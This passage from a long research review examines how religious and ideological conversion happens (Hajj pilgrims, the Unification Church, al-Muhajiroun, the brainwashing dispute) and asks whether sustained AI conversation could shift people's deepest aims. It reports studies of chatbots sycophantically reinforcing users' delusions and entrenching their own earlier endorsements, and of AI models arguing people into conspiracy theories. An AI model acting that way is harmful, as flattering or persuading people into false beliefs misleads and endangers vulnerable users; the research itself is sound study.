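The pilgrims also became more observant. They were 26 percent more likely to pray regularly in a mosque, and the share who regularly fasted outside Ramadan nearly doubled, to about 9 percent. They were also 22 percent more likely than non-pilgrims to say that people of different religions are equal, and 11 percent more likely to say that they can live together in harmony. Some people had feared that greater devotion would bring hostility to outsiders, and British intelligence services had begun monitoring pilgrims after learning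 that some of the 2005 London transport bombers had been on the Hajj.

Most of these shifts were modest. The indices for religious practice and tolerance, each of which combined several related questions, moved by 0.10 to 0.16 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers varied. Pilgrims' views seem to have changed only where Islamic doctrine allowed it. They thought better of women's abilities and were more in favour of girls' education, but they were no more likely to question unequal inheritance rules or a husband's authority at home.

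The applicants were already Muslims who had paid about $2,000 each, roughly two and a half times Pakistan's annual income per head, for the chance to go on the Hajj. None of them changed religion, so at most they underwent what Travisano calls alternation. Their answers about equality and peace may reflect new values or only new beliefs about what other people are like. Clingingsmith and colleagues acknowledge that completing the Hajj may have given people enough religious standing to voice opinions they already held.

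The survey has other weaknesses. Researchers reached 66.5 percent of the winners they tried to interview but only 60 percent of the losers, although the results held when they left out the areas where this gap was largest. They also relied on what people said about themselves. Nearly half of the lottery's applicants could not read, so the effects might differ in other populations.

The changes probably came from meeting other kinds of Muslims. Pilgrims knew more than people who stayed home about how Muslims differ from one another, but did not gain more formal religious knowledge. Their opinion of Indonesians, whom they saw more of than any other foreign pilgrims except Saudis, improved more than their opinion of any other nationality. Pilgrims in smaller parties, who had more chance to mix, changed more on several measures. The researchers found no change in pilgrims' social standing after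 they returned, which makes it less likely that the pilgrims were living up to a new role.

The Hajj findings are therefore good evidence that a few weeks of immersion can change attitudes for at least several months. But the pilgrims were immersed in one faith practised in many ways, and they came back more tolerant of differences. Clingingsmith and colleagues suggest that pilgrims from countries with more liberal views of women might return more conservative, because they too would move towards the average opinion of the people around them. If immersion generally moves people towards the views around them, 40 days among people who all gave the same explanation of everything could have had a very different effect. The lottery results are not a direct test of this, and they do not separate the effect of the other pilgrims from those of ritual, travel and physical hardship.

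### Long conversations with a chatbot

Nobody has assigned people at random to months of all-day conversation with an AI system. The trials described earlier required only a few minutes a day. The 19 people who gave researchers their chat logs after suffering delusions come closer to the immersion that Lofland and Stark described. Some of their logs contain many thousands of messages.

The chatbots' messages to these users were quite uniform. Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 80 percent of them. They also found that conversations tended to run much longer after a message that expressed romantic interest or friendship. A bond with a chatbot might therefore increase a person's exposure to it, just as friendship with Kim brought people to her meetings. But people who were already planning to talk for hours may simply have been more likely to say something affectionate.

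Such counts cannot show whether the chatbots influenced the users or only echoed them. People have long had delusions about radio and television, such as that a broadcaster was speaking to them personally, but this does not mean the broadcasts made them delusional. A user who was losing touch with reality might have kept doing so whatever the chatbot replied. Inducing delusions in an experiment would be unethical, so for *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Ashish Mehta and colleagues looked for evidence in the order of the messages.

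The researchers used 390,447 messages from the 19 users. A language model had labelled each message by whether its writer seemed to endorse something impossible or extremely implausible. The researchers then estimated four ways a delusional message could make later messages more likely to be delusional. The chatbot could influence the user, which they called reinforcement, and the user could influence the chatbot, which they called mirroring. Each could also influence its own later messages, which they called entrenchment in the user and self-consistency in the chatbot.

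### How influence fades and builds up

The model keeps a running total of influence for each path. Every delusional message adds 1 to the total, and the total then shrinks by a fixed proportion each time the person or chatbot on the receiving end writes a message. In symbols:

z(t) = e^(−λ) × [z(t − 1) + u(t)]

For the path from chatbot to user, z(t) is the total when the user writes message number t, and u(t) is the number of delusional messages the chatbot has sent since the user's previous one. The decay rate, λ, determines how fast influence fades. A second equation turns the totals into a prediction about the user's message:

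log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's baseline, z₁ is the total from the chatbot, z₂ is the total from the user's own earlier messages, and each β is the strength of the corresponding path. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A value of 0 means an even chance, and a negative value means a lower one.

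For a typical user, the baseline log-odds that a given message would be delusional were −2.98, or about a 5 percent chance. One delusional reply from the chatbot raises that chance to about 8 percent. The strength of the chatbot's influence was 1.25, but the first equation multiplies the new message as well as the old total by e^(−λ), so the influence starts to fade before it has any effect. With a decay rate of 0.86, only 42 percent of it remains by the time the user next writes, and the reply adds 0.53 to the log-odds. Adding the full 1.25 would overstate the chance, at about 15 percent.

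The next table continues the example for a user who has not yet endorsed a delusion in the conversation, so only the chatbot's influence counts.

| User's message | Chatbot sends one delusional message, just before the user's first | Chatbot sends one before every user message |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Second | 6.0% | 9.7% |
| Third | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| After many more | 4.8% | 11.3% |

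The effect of a single reply halves about every 0.8 user messages (ln 2/λ, where λ is the decay rate), so it has almost gone by the user's third message. When the chatbot keeps repeating itself, each new reply arrives before the effect of the last has gone, and the total builds up. But the total soon levels off, because the amount lost at each turn catches up with the amount added.

In this example, the tenth hour of conversation would add almost nothing to the direct effect of the first. The full effect could be larger, because a user who begins to endorse the delusion also starts to influence himself, and some users were more responsive than average.

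The model was also not designed to detect slow change. It resets every total to zero when a new conversation begins and gives each user a single baseline for the whole log. It therefore cannot directly represent a gradual shift in a user's outlook over six months, such as a convert might undergo in a communal house. This makes it better evidence about what happens within a conversation than about the effects of months of conversation.

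### The chatbot's influence on itself

The four paths differed in strength and in how long they lasted. The last column of the table below shows how many messages later the researchers could still detect a link with the earlier level of influence.

| Path | Average increase in log-odds | Share of messages where it raised the odds by at least 65% | Messages over which it persisted |
|---|---|---|---|
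| Chatbot to user | 0.38 | 30.3% | 9 |
| User to self | 0.39 | 28.3% | 10 |
| User to chatbot | 0.24 | 12.5% | 4 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.09 | 47.1% | 17 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded very quickly. The chatbot's influence on the user lasted longer. Although its half-life was short, it persisted over nine messages because the chatbot kept sending new delusional messages.

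The chatbot's influence on itself was by far the strongest, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message would be delusional. A language model writes a likely continuation of the conversation so far, which includes its own earlier replies. Once it has endorsed a delusion, endorsing it again is consistent with that conversation. Making a chatbot less prone to agreeing with its users might therefore solve only part of the problem, because it would also need to be able to abandon its own earlier mistakes.

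This makes a chatbot a little like the housemates who held firm when a convert wavered. But Kim taught her followers a doctrine most of them had never heard of, while the sharpest rises in these conversations tended to come from the user. Someone who talks to a chatbot all day may mostly hear his own idea repeated long after he would otherwise have dropped it. If he is a president with a passing wish for revenge on a neighbouring country, that repetition could be enough to do harm.

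But the comparison with the housemates is incomplete, because Mehta and colleagues modelled only messages that endorsed delusions and left the effects of refusals and corrections for later work. Their results therefore don't show what usually happened when a user began to doubt a delusion. The chatbot might have talked the user out of those doubts, as Moon's followers did for one another, or agreed that the user had been mistaken.

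### How much the two-way model proves

The researchers fitted a second model without the path from chatbot to user to test whether the chatbots were only echoing their users. The full model fitted the messages substantially better, which supports the idea of a feedback loop. But with so many messages, even a weak influence would improve the fit by more than chance, so the estimates above are a better measure of how strong the influence is. The chatbot's average effect on the user, 0.38, multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 1.5.

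The researchers say they measured prediction over time, which is weaker than proof of cause. A chatbot's messages can help predict what a user writes next without changing it. For example, a user might spend an evening discussing a theory from a video, and both he and the chatbot would write delusional messages until the topic changed.

Labelling errors could also be mistaken for influence. Trained raters often disagreed about which messages were delusional. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.53 on users' messages and 0.60 on the chatbots' messages. A majority of raters rejected about a third of the language model's "delusional" labels on users' messages. The language model also read the three preceding messages for context. If a delusional reply from the chatbot made the language model more likely to label the user's next message delusional, the statistical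 model would count this as the chatbot's influence on the user. The estimated effect lasts about as long as that three-message window, so this possibility is worth checking.

Like studies made up only of converts, this sample leaves out people who did not change. Others have surely talked to chatbots for just as long without losing touch with reality or giving up their old commitments, but they had no reason to send in their logs.

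The labels record whether someone endorsed an implausible idea, not what that person wanted. But the method needs only a yes or no for each message, so researchers could instead label whether a message treats some aim, such as national prestige, as worth any sacrifice. They could then test whether a chatbot's messages predict the user's. To study conversion, they would also have to let the user's baseline change from month to month.

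## The part that argument and doctrine play

Lester, one of Moon's early American followers, turned his life over to Kim before he believed everything she taught. Weeks later he told an observer that he had not fully reconciled the doctrine with his intellect, but that Kim "keeps answering more and more questions that are in my mind". Kim had similarly lived in Moon's house in Korea because she enjoyed his company, although she could not then agree with his message. She only later decided that it was true.

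Lofland and Stark took both stories to show that affection comes before belief. But Lester still wanted answers, and nobody knows whether he would have stayed if Kim had been unable to give him any. His persistent questions are hard to explain if converts simply adopt their friends' opinions.

### Six types of conversion

Lofland himself did not think the 1965 model covered every convert. According to Greil and Rudy, he complained in 1978 that too many researchers were applying it to new groups instead of developing their own models. *Conversion motifs* (Lofland and Skonovd, 1981) described six types of conversion, which differ partly in how much pressure other people apply and whether someone believes before taking part.

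| Type | How it typically happens | Social pressure | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual | Private study, through books, lectures or broadcasts | Little or none | Belief |
| Mystical | A sudden, overwhelming experience, like Paul's on the road to Damascus | Little or none | Belief |
| Experimental | Trying out the practices to see whether they work | Low | Taking part |
| Affectional | Growing attached to believers | Medium | Taking part |
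| Revivalist | Strong emotion in an excited crowd | High | Taking part |
| Coercive | Confinement, fear and forced confession | High | Taking part |

Moon's early followers mostly fit the affectional type. Coercive conversion, which is what people usually mean by "brainwashing", is extremely rare, as Juliette Galonnier explains in *Radicalization in Theory and Practice*.

In an intellectual conversion, someone studies a doctrine alone, comes to believe it, and only then looks for other believers, if at all. In the affectional type, a friend mainly helps by making an unfamiliar claim credible, but a solitary reader can judge the claim by how well it explains her own life and fits what she already thinks. She needs only a good account of the doctrine and time to think about it. Lofland and Skonovd considered this type fairly uncommon in 1981, but expected it to spread as the media made it easier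 to learn about a religion without meeting anyone who practised it.

An AI system fits the intellectual type best, because it cannot gather a crowd or lock anyone up, and it can only partly imitate a friend. Like a book, it can explain a doctrine as often as the reader wants, but it can also answer the reader's own objections, as Kim did for Lester. However, it can argue against the doctrine a minute later, which Kim would not have done.

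### Seventy converts to Islam

A study of 70 English converts to Islam suggests that intellectual conversion is common but seldom happens without other influences. According to The Fountain's *Conversion patterns*, 50 described an intellectual conversion, in which they doubted their earlier beliefs and then found Islam logically consistent. Personal contact with Muslims was important to 46, and 42 tried out the religion before joining. *Conversion Motifs Among British Converts to Islam* (2000), a journal article apparently based on the same interviews, puts each of these three types of conversion at about 67 percent.

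These categories overlap a great deal. Of the 70 converts, 50 had intellectual conversions and 46 had affectional ones, so at least 26 must have had conversions that were both. All but nine of the 70 had also had long contact with Muslims before they decided to convert, so at least 41 of the 50 intellectual converts had known Muslims while they studied. Sixteen people first came across Islam through reading, but at least seven of them must also have had long contact with Muslims before converting.

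The converts may also have overstated the role of reasoning. Logic is a more flattering reason to convert than marriage, and 14 of the 70 were married or engaged to a Muslim when they converted. But people who say that friends mattered may still have needed the arguments. The interviews can't show whether these people would still have converted without the arguments, or without the personal ties.

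Some doctrines are easier to learn alone than others. Galonnier describes why Salafism, a movement that seeks to return to the Islam of the first Muslims, appeals to converts. Its followers base religious authority on mastery of the texts, so a newcomer who did not grow up in a Muslim family is at no disadvantage. In one long-term French study, between a quarter and a third of the Salafis interviewed were converts. (Many Salafis strictly oppose violence.) An AI system could probably teach such a doctrine more easily than one that people learn by living in a community.

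### How far a doctrine must fit earlier beliefs

If argument persuades people by building on what they already think, a doctrine should appeal mainly to people who are already close to it. Some writers on communism had claimed roughly this, while others thought an ideology's content hardly mattered if its movement seemed successful. Lofland and Stark thought both views too extreme. They found that converts needed to believe already only that spirits are active and that the universe has a purpose, and many had not been fundamentalist Christians.

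Those two beliefs were vague, and Moon's doctrine made them specific. Someone who already thought she had been put on earth for a reason could now learn what the reason was. The doctrine also appealed to the frustrated ambitions that most of the early converts had. The group promised them they would be almost gods for eternity, with the best positions going to those who joined before 1967. Members told recruits they were getting in on the ground floor of something big.

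The converts to Islam already shared more of their new faith's beliefs. In The Fountain's *English converts to Islam*, 58 of the 70 converts had believed in God before converting, although only eight were practising the religion they grew up in. Several had objected to the Trinity or to original sin, which Islam also rejects. Most of them found in Islam an answer to a doubt they already had, as well as a new doctrine.

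These findings show that a person may need to agree with only a little of a doctrine to convert, but not how much agreement makes conversion likely. Many people who believe in spirits and a purposeful universe would never have joined Moon's group. The required beliefs probably also vary by movement, since most of the Nichiren Shoshu converts had not previously looked to religion to solve their problems.

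A political leader is likely to hold equally broad beliefs, for example that her country has a special role in history and that she came to power for a reason. An advisor could use those two beliefs to argue for many different programmes. Someone who looked only at how much a programme differed from her existing policies might therefore underestimate how easily she could come to accept it.

### Teaching in al-Muhajiroun

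Al-Muhajiroun was a London-based group that wanted to establish Islamic states, including one in Britain. Members paid dues, gave the group a third of their salaries and attended an exhausting schedule of weekly activities, and some went to prison. To find out why anyone would accept such sacrifices, Quintan Wiktorowicz interviewed activists in Britain in 2002 and attended lessons and demonstrations. Teaching plays a larger part in his explanation, published in *Radical Islam Rising* (2005), than in the 1965 model.

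As Christine Fair explains in a 2007 review of the book, Wiktorowicz divides the process into three parts. It begins with a "cognitive opening", in which an experience such as discrimination, money troubles or political repression makes someone less certain of what they believed. The person then has to accept the group's leader, Omar Bakri Mohammed, as a credible interpreter of Islam. Finally, lessons persuade the person that risky activism is in their own interest.

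Activists also tried to create the opening. Bakri advised finding out what worried someone most, according to a review in Middle East Quarterly. In his example, a conversation with a man from Bangladesh might start with terrorism there and move on to food prices, the shortage of doctors and the slow courts. If the man saw all of these as signs of general mismanagement, he might consider replacing the whole system.

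The lessons relied on a fairly simple argument. According to a passage from the book quoted in Vridar's *Does growing dewy eyed at the mere mention of paradise lead to suicidal terrorism* (2016), the group presented its own strategy, including high-risk activism, as the only way to enter Paradise. Someone who accepted this claim and wanted to be saved had a strong reason to risk prison.

In one sense, this argument did not change the recruit's deepest value. He had probably hoped for Paradise before, and the lessons changed his belief about how to get there. But if he had given salvation little thought and now arranged his work, money and friendships around it, the value had moved from the edge of his life to the centre, which Snow and Machalek would count as conversion. An argument can therefore convert someone by persuading them that a value they already hold has consequences for everything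 else.

Teaching alone did not turn most students into activists. The group had about 160 formal members and another 700 followers who took lessons, many of whom seem to have enjoyed the religious education without taking on the risks of activism.

Wiktorowicz also surveyed 104 London Muslims as a rough comparison group. One of the main differences he found was that those who did not join had a firm grounding in their faith before any crisis, while those who joined did not. Perhaps the people who did not join already had answers to Bakri's arguments, but they may also have had more friends at an ordinary mosque. The survey was also small and unrepresentative. Only 73 of the 350 paper forms came back, and another 31 people answered online.

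Later fieldwork found that companionship played a larger part in the process. Kenney's *What is to be Done about al-Muhajiroun* draws on 97 interviews with 48 activists, most of them conducted between 2010 and 2015. Recruits studied Bakri's teachings in small, invitation-only circles, but they also shared meals and spent long hours together, and they came to trust the activists before they accepted the ideology. Wali's *Islamist Indoctrination*, by contrast, describes the process in Hizb ut-Tahrir, from which al-Muhajiroun had split, as narrowly cognitive. Both accounts could be right, since they describe different groups.

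By 2002 Bakri had abandoned the rationalist theology he used to teach and adopted Salafism, which came close to testing whether his followers cared more about the doctrine or the teacher. Some of the less committed members began to doubt his authority, and a few left. The most devoted members, who had given up the most for his teaching, took the change as a sign of his piety and maturity. This suggests that they had come to trust him more than any of his arguments, although they still agreed with him about the Islamic state.

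Others doubt that doctrine has much effect. The political scientist Olivier Roy argues that many young jihadists first want violence or a dramatic cause, then use an extreme version of Islam to justify it. If he is right, the doctrine mainly affects whom they attack and what they say about it. His argument better fits people who joined the Islamic State knowing little about Islam than it does al-Muhajiroun's members, who sat through years of lessons.

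### Learning extremism online

People who become extremists alone at a computer are the closest parallel to intellectual conversion in research on radicalization. In May 2010 Roshonara Choudhry, a 21-year-old who had been a promising student at King's College London, stabbed the MP Stephen Timms because he had voted for the Iraq war. She told police that she had listened to more than 100 hours of lectures by the al-Qaeda preacher Anwar al-Awlaki. Investigators found no extremist friends, and her family had known nothing about it.

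Even here, it is hard to separate the effect of argument from other influences. She spent a hundred hours listening to Awlaki and may have come to feel that she knew him. Her explanation also started from a belief many Muslims already hold, that they should not stand by while other Muslims suffer. The lectures seem to have persuaded her that this duty required violence.

Cases like hers are unusual. Paul Gill and colleagues examined 223 convicted terrorists in Britain for *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (2017). Most had used the internet to learn or plan, but those who learned online were more likely than the others to have also met fellow extremists in person. Galonnier cites French researchers who call lone-wolf radicalization mostly a myth. She argues that nobody really converts alone, because people need others to confirm that their new beliefs make sense.

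A study of 235 convicted extremists in England and Wales, published by Jonathan Kenyon and colleagues in 2021, is more consistent with some people radicalizing alone. They used assessments written by prison and probation staff to separate people radicalized mainly online from those radicalized in person or in both ways. Those radicalized mainly online had the fewest ties to other extremists, and the assessors judged them less engaged with their cause. This fits the view that ideas encountered online can change opinions without a local group, but produce a weaker commitment. However, people radicalized online may still have had company, since people also make friends in chat groups, and a sample of convicts leaves out everyone who read the same material and did nothing.

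### A randomized moral argument

None of these studies isolates the effect of argument, but an experiment by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer comes closer. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), they randomly assigned 1,143 university students to read and discuss an article on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Later, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. Campus restaurant receipts showed that meat fell from 52 to 45 percent of the meat group's purchases and stayed at 52 percent of the charity group's.

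Argument can therefore change moral opinions and behavior, at least for a few weeks and when the change requires little sacrifice. But most of these students presumably disliked cruelty to animals already. The article could have changed their minds by showing them that what they ate conflicted with a value they held. The lessons in al-Muhajiroun worked the same way.

To persuade someone by moral argument that an aim is worth pursuing for its own sake, a speaker may always have to start from something the listener already cares about. The listener may end up ranking her values differently, or drop one that depended on a mistaken belief. A reason unconnected to anything she values is unlikely to move her, though a friend can change what she cares about without giving her a reason.

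### What AI systems have argued people into

AI systems are now very good at argument. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. About a quarter of the participants no longer thought the theory was more likely true than false.

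In follow-up studies, the effect was about as large when people thought they were talking to a human expert, and much smaller when the researchers told the model to persuade without using facts. Costello and others found in a 2026 study of 2,724 people that GPT-4o could argue people into conspiracy theories about as well as out of them. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories.

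Factual claims are also central to political persuasion by AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain and found that replies packed with factual claims were the most persuasive, though often less accurate. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Attitude changes can fade, however, as most of the change did in the text-dialogue experiment described earlier.

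The table below sets out what these studies measured, and how people could have changed in this way without changing their deepest values.

| What changed | How long it lasted | How it could happen with the same values |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | At least two months | The person learns that the evidence is weak |
| Attitudes to political issues | Mostly gone after about ten months | The person expects a policy to have different effects |
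| Donations to charity | A single decision | The person already cared, and learns that the charity helps |

People persuaded by facts have usually changed their minds about how the world is, so success in these experiments doesn't show that an AI system can change terminal commitments. Failure wouldn't show that it can't, because Lofland and Stark's converts took months to change while living among people who cared about them. Even a complete lack of effect after one conversation would be weak evidence of what a year of daily conversations would do.

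Experiments on moral questions have the same gap. In a 2023 study by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, ChatGPT's advice affected whether people thought it right to sacrifice one life to save five, and most underestimated its influence. But the study tested one judgment about an imaginary case, and the participants' values may not have changed. The multi-week trials described earlier mainly tracked feelings such as loneliness and attachment, how people used the AI, and how they got on with others. A useful trial would ask people what they would give up for particular aims, have them talk to an AI system for several weeks, and then ask again months after they stopped.

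### Whose arguments get a hearing

The evidence best fits the view that personal ties and crises determine whose arguments people take seriously, and that those arguments then help determine what they come to believe. Lester listened to Kim because he was devoted to her, but she still had to answer his questions. The man from Bangladesh might have ignored a stranger's theory of government if the stranger had not begun with the price of food. The students in the meat experiment had no tie to the author they read, but their course required them to consider his argument.

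This also explains why people can accept an argument and still not act on it, as happened with Galanter's late dropouts and probably with many of the students who never became members of Bakri's group. They had been persuaded, but their jobs, families and friends still affected what they were willing to do.

Bakri's followers had to find people in a crisis, work out what was troubling them and earn their trust. The user of an AI system does much of this herself. She starts the conversation, describes the problem that worries her most and asks what to do, often when her usual answers have stopped working. A finance minister whose budget has just collapsed may be in that position, and she asks because she already thinks the answer is worth hearing.

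## How often people convert, and how long it lasts

Most people who spend time with friendly believers and hear their arguments do not convert. The best-known count of how many people convert comes from the Unification Church in Britain, more than a decade after Lofland and Stark studied the church's first American followers.

### A thousand workshop guests

In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (2011) describes following more than a thousand people who agreed to attend one of the movement's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who did had left of their own accord within two years. Barker had independent funding for her research and a complete list of British members from which to draw a random sample.

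That leaves fewer than five in every hundred. A review of her book *The Making of a Moonie* in The Spectator (1984) put the share who were full-time members two years later at 4 percent. Other summaries of the book give different figures for how many joined for more than a week, but all report that very few stayed. Galanter found a similar result in a smaller American study, in which 9 percent of 104 potential converts joined.

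The conversion rate depends heavily on which group it is measured in. People who attend a weekend religious workshop are already more interested than most. Among everyone who visited a Unification centre at least once, fewer than one in 200 belonged to the movement two years later.

People outside the movement thought it was far more successful than it was. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Unification Church members, many indignant listeners complained to the station. One, the chair of an anti-cult group, said he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, because hundreds may have joined and then left. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, adds that people were more likely to count converts than defectors. Neither the movement, which wanted to look successful, nor its opponents, who wanted it to look dangerous, had much reason to correct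 the total.

### The brainwashing dispute

The idea that cults brainwash people grew out of research on prisoners. In 1961 the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton published a study of 25 Westerners who had been in Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese people who had gone through "thought reform", mostly outside prison. Their captors or instructors controlled what they heard, demanded confessions and treated doubt as a moral failing. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who also studied prisoners of the Chinese, called the process coercive persuasion and divided it into three stages. Captors first broke down the prisoner's confidence in his view of himself ("unfreezing"), then offered a new one ("changing"), and finally rewarded him for holding it ("refreezing").

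Chinese thought reform made many prisoners confess or cooperate, but few of the Westerners Lifton interviewed seemed to keep a communist outlook after their release. Of the several thousand American prisoners who survived the Korean War, 21 refused to go home, and most of them eventually returned. So even captors with complete control over people's lives seldom produced conversions that lasted after release.

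The psychologist Margaret Singer, who had worked with returned prisoners of war, argued that cults could get similar results without locking anyone up. In her account, a group changes a newcomer's surroundings and habits step by step while hiding where the steps lead. She made this argument as a witness in several lawsuits. In 1987 the American Psychological Association declined to accept a report by a task force she chaired, partly because its reviewers found the report not rigorous enough. The board responsible also said it lacked enough information to take a position on the question.

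Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, observed that most supporters of the brainwashing thesis were psychologists or psychiatrists, while most sociologists rejected it. The supporters had rarely studied current members and relied mainly on former ones, especially those whom "deprogrammers" had held captive until they renounced the faith. These deprogrammed members condemned their old movements more strongly than people who had left by themselves. But a sociologist who samples from a membership list will miss the people who left in distress.

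Barker argued against the brainwashing explanation on the grounds that 90 percent of the guests resisted the workshops, so they were not irresistible, and most of the converts later left, so the effects were not irreversible. She also did not believe the members' claim that they had chosen without any outside pressure. She thought both the person and the surroundings mattered, and set out to discover how they combined.

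Michael Langone, a psychologist who worked with former cult members, replied that 4 percent is a remarkably high rate for such a short contact. About 1 percent of the people at Billy Graham's evangelical rallies came forward when he called, and they then went home to their families and jobs. The Unification Church's 4 percent became full-time members. Other defenders of the idea of mind control added that nobody had claimed it works on everyone, any more than a painkiller does.

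Differences between the audiences weaken the comparison with Graham. His stadium crowds included many committed Christians with no need to convert, while everyone at a Unification workshop had agreed to spend days with the group. Langone was right that a low average can hide a large effect on a few people. But a workshop could also produce a figure of 4 percent if it only introduced suitable people to a way of life they liked. Barker's count is not enough to distinguish between these two possibilities, because nobody assigned guests to the workshops at random.

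In the late 1990s, the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki proposed a narrower theory, that brainwashing is mainly a way to keep members rather than recruit them. A group can make the thought of leaving so painful that a member stays even when he would like to go. Zablocki called the result a deployable agent, a member who keeps carrying out the leader's wishes without supervision.

Barker's 90 percent figure does not count against Zablocki's version, because it concerns people who never joined. Her finding that most converts left within two years is harder to reconcile with it, although Zablocki could answer that the process takes hold only in those who stay longer. To test that answer, researchers would need a measure of how hard it is for members to leave that does not depend on who left. Otherwise anyone who stays for a long time will look brainwashed, including people who stay because they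 are happy.

The dispute lasted partly because it mattered so much in court. In the United States, the constitution protects the free exercise of religion, and Robbins points out in *Constructing cultist mind control* that a claim of coerced membership gets around this protection by implying that the religion was never freely chosen. Both sides therefore argued about whether members were free or controlled, although most of the evidence concerned how many people joined and left. That evidence rules out a technique that reliably converts anyone exposed to it, but it leaves open the possibility that a few people in every hundred come under an influence they would have refused had they understood it.

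### A randomized religious programme

A trial in the Philippines comes closer to showing what religious teaching does by itself. In *Randomizing religion*, Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2021) studied a Christian charity's programme for extremely poor households, which consisted of 15 weekly meetings on Protestant theology and values, health, and ways of earning a living. The researchers randomly assigned 320 communities to four groups. One group received all the lessons, one only the religious lessons, one only the health and livelihood lessons, and one nothing. The researchers could then compare all the households offered religious lessons with all those that were not, regardless of whether they were offered the practical ones.

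Six months after the programme ended, households offered the religious lessons were more religious and had higher incomes than households that weren't. They were no more satisfied with their lives, and they ranked their economic position lower relative to other people's. At 30 months, the researchers no longer found a significant difference in religiosity, but those offered the lessons were still more likely to call themselves Protestant and less likely to call themselves Catholic.

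The change in religious label thus lasted longer than the increase in devotion. A person may keep going to a new church for the company after losing enthusiasm, or may just keep giving the same answer to a survey. Almost all of these people were already Christians, so a move from Catholic to Protestant may have been closer to alternation than to conversion. The lack of a significant difference at 30 months also doesn't prove that the effect had fallen to zero.

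The long follow-up makes the trial by Bryan and colleagues especially useful. Clingingsmith and colleagues interviewed their pilgrims five to eight months after the Hajj and found clear changes. If Bryan and colleagues had stopped at six months, they would also have reported a rise in religiosity, without knowing that it would fade. Most studies of AI and attitudes have stopped much earlier than six months.

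### What changes in a convert

When conversion lasts, it seems to change some parts of a person far more than others. Raymond Paloutzian, James Richardson and Lewis Rambo reviewed the evidence in *Religious Conversion and Personality Change* (1999), using the psychologist Dan McAdams's three levels of personality.

| Level | Examples | Change after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Basic traits | How outgoing, anxious or conscientious someone is | Little |
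| Aims and concerns | Goals, values, attitudes | Can be profound |
| Life story | Identity, sense of purpose | Can be profound |

A shy, tidy accountant who converts will probably stay shy and tidy, but he may want entirely different things from life. Terminal commitments belong to the second level of personality, one of the two that can change.

The evidence for the first row is stronger than for the other two because psychologists have standard questionnaires for basic traits, and converts have no special reason to misreport traits such as tidiness. Much of the evidence about goals and life stories comes from converts' own accounts, which conversion can alter.

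The pattern could make a change in a powerful person hard to spot. People who work with a minister every day know her temper, her jokes and how she runs a meeting. These could all stay the same while her ultimate aims changed, and her colleagues might take her familiar manner as evidence that her aims were the same too.

### Leaving a movement

Converts leave even very demanding groups, usually without help. Barker reports that a large majority of the first group of children born to Unification Church members and raised in the church also left later. They left even though they had believing parents, believing friends and years of immersion, which is more than any recruit had.

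Many parents of converts in the 1970s did not expect their children to leave on their own. Some paid deprogrammers tens of thousands of dollars to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they gave up the faith. According to Barker, many of these captives went back to the movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. Without deprogramming, they would more likely than not have left within a couple of years.

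People who leave voluntarily tend not to feel that the group controlled their minds. In the 1980s the sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had each chosen to leave one of three controversial movements. Two-thirds said they were wiser for the experience, and only 9 percent said the group had duped or brainwashed them. These answers are no more neutral than those of deprogrammed members, since believing that they learned something is more comfortable than believing that they were fooled.

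Someone can leave a group without giving up its aims. Researchers on terrorism call leaving "disengagement" and abandoning the extreme views "deradicalization". *Why They Leave* (2017), by Mary Beth Altier and colleagues, examined 87 autobiographies by people who had been involved in terrorism. The writers more often said they left because of disappointment with the group's strategy, quarrels with its leaders or exhaustion than because they had stopped believing in the cause. Someone who leaves over poor leadership may later join a better-run group.

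A person's feelings can also lag behind a sincere change of values. In a 2017 study, Pete Simi and colleagues interviewed 89 former American white supremacists. Many had rejected racism but still had unwanted hostile thoughts and reactions, which some compared to an addiction. So a decision-maker who later rejected aims she had adopted from an AI advisor might still react as if she held them.

### When a prophecy fails

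*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the most famous study of what believers do when events refute their doctrine, reported that they became more committed. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago woman who said that beings from another planet had warned her of a great flood. It was due on 21 December 1954, and a flying saucer was supposed to rescue the faithful. When neither came, Martin announced that the group's faith had saved the world. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then began looking for converts, because winning new believers eased the discomfort of having been wrong, which Festinger called cognitive dissonance.

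Thomas Kelly challenged nearly all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using newly unsealed papers from the study. He found that the group had tried to win converts well before the date, that Martin took back the prediction, and that her followers soon dispersed and stopped recruiting. The observers also interfered. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted he helped bring about the story's climax. Kelly argues that the three researchers knew their central claims were false.

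His findings remove the best-known evidence that refutation strengthens belief, but they do not show that refutation always destroys belief. Researchers have tested cognitive dissonance in many laboratory experiments that do not depend on Martin's group. Martin continued for decades, under another name, to claim that she received messages from space, so she kept her view of the universe even though she gave up the date she had predicted. Moon's American followers expected the world to be restored by 1967, and their movement became famous in the early 1970s, after that had failed to happen. But so many people joined and left that its later members were often not the ones who had been disappointed.

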